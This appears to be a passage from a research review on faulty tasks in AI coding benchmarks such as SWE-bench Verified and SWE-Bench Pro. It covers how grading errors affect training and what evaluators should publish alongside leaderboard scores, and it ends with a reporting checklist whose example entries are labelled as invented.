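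Faulty tasks do more damage when a model sometimes solves them. In pandas-53409, the request was to deprecate one way of passing JSON data to the pandas library. It didn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developer's exact text. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developer's sentence and passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Training then favoured the two that matched the text. In moto-5137, 30 of 40 attempts did what the report asked and earned no reward. The test also checked a second feature that nobody had mentioned, so the only attempt that earned a reward was one that went beyond the request.

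Zhang and colleagues then trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each:

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with stricter tests added | 62.6% | 57.3% |

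Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 and 2.7 points, while replacing the never-solved tasks gave no overall gain. This is the best available evidence that false rejections harm training, but it isn't conclusive. On each benchmark, some runs on the original tasks beat some runs on the audited tasks. The audited set also contained more difficult tasks that the model could learn from, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of removing misleading rewards.

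Two other projects had similar results. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found that never-solved tasks were more often of poor quality. Training on filtered tasks improved its model on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark, but not on SWE-bench Verified. The filter removed tasks with unclear descriptions as well as those with mismatched tests, so the gain can't be credited only to removing tasks that cause false rejections. Liu and colleagues compared 7,500 tasks that passed their audit with 7,500 that it rejected, and the passing set did better at all five points where they measured both.

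The effect of false acceptances is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable effect from adding stricter tests, but their new tests covered only 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks whose original tests had accepted a plausible wrong patch. A model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while one trained with the original tests never got above 55.5% in 350 steps. Most comparisons in that study used a single run.

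A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee good training either. In controlled experiments on a simple task, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that some patterns of grading error slowed learning, while others stopped it or made performance collapse. Neither the total error rate nor 1 − *r* − *a*, the denominator of the correction formula, predicted which would happen. Anyone choosing training tasks needs to know which behaviour the errors reward as well as how often they occur.

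### What to publish with a score

Readers can't make most of the corrections above if a leaderboard publishes only a percentage. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a rule under which each score should come with the results of the benchmark's manual review, the unstated details that its tests require, the checks for leaked answers, the remaining uncertainty and a second score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI announced the faults in both benchmarks without publishing labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, nobody else can recalculate a score using only the sound tasks.

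Ganhotra notes that OpenAI put an asterisk about evidence of memorisation on the SWE-Bench Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement, and that Anthropic included a similar note in its release of Claude Opus 4.7. These footnotes are inadequate because readers can't work out from them how much the scores should change. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how the company had checked its tasks.

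Companies have good reason to keep some tasks private, since publishing them risks contamination. But they could still publish the number of tasks, the review rules, the share that reviewers rejected and the results of regrading a sample.

Wu and colleagues' reporting protocol tracks individual patches and includes the number at every stage, because a percentage can mislead when its denominator changes. In one study they cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using AI-written tests. The number of patches that passed both those tests and the hidden ones rose from 179 to 187. However, among patches that passed the AI-written tests, the share that failed the hidden ones also rose, from 50 of 229 (21.8%) to 64 of 251 (25.5%), which looks like a decline in performance when reported alone.

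Evaluators following the protocol also count how many correct patches survive each check. In a comparison described by Wu and colleagues, a repair tool's top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases without the PATCH-SIM filter and in 127 with it. Counting only the wrong patches the filter removed would have missed this loss. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their protocol leads to better decisions.

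The two proposals fit together well. This checklist combines them, with entries for an invented system:

| Item | What to publish | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | The benchmark release, any edits to descriptions or tests, the model version and what the system could look up | SWE-bench Verified, unedited; no internet; later commits removed |
| Attempts | How many patches the system wrote per task and how it chose one | One patch per task |
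| Denominators | Counts at every stage, including runs that crashed | 500 tasks: 396 passed, 100 failed, 4 crashed and count as failures (79.2%) |
| Audited subset score | The score on tasks that reviewers judged sound, chosen without looking at this system's results | 352 of 400 (88.0%) |
| Hidden requirements | Names, wording and values that the tests demand but the description omits | A list for the other 100 tasks, of which the system passed 44 |
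| Leakage checks | The method used and the tasks where the model recalled or looked up the fix | Recalled the reference patch for 12 tasks |
| Retention of correct patches | In a regraded random sample, the share of correct patches that passed, and of incorrect ones | 43 of 48 correct patches passed, and 2 of 9 incorrect ones |
| Unresolved cases | Patches that reviewers couldn't decide about, and the range they leave open | 3 of 60, so between 80% and 85% of the sample is correct |
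| Cost of checking | Reviewers' time and computing costs | 25 hours of review |
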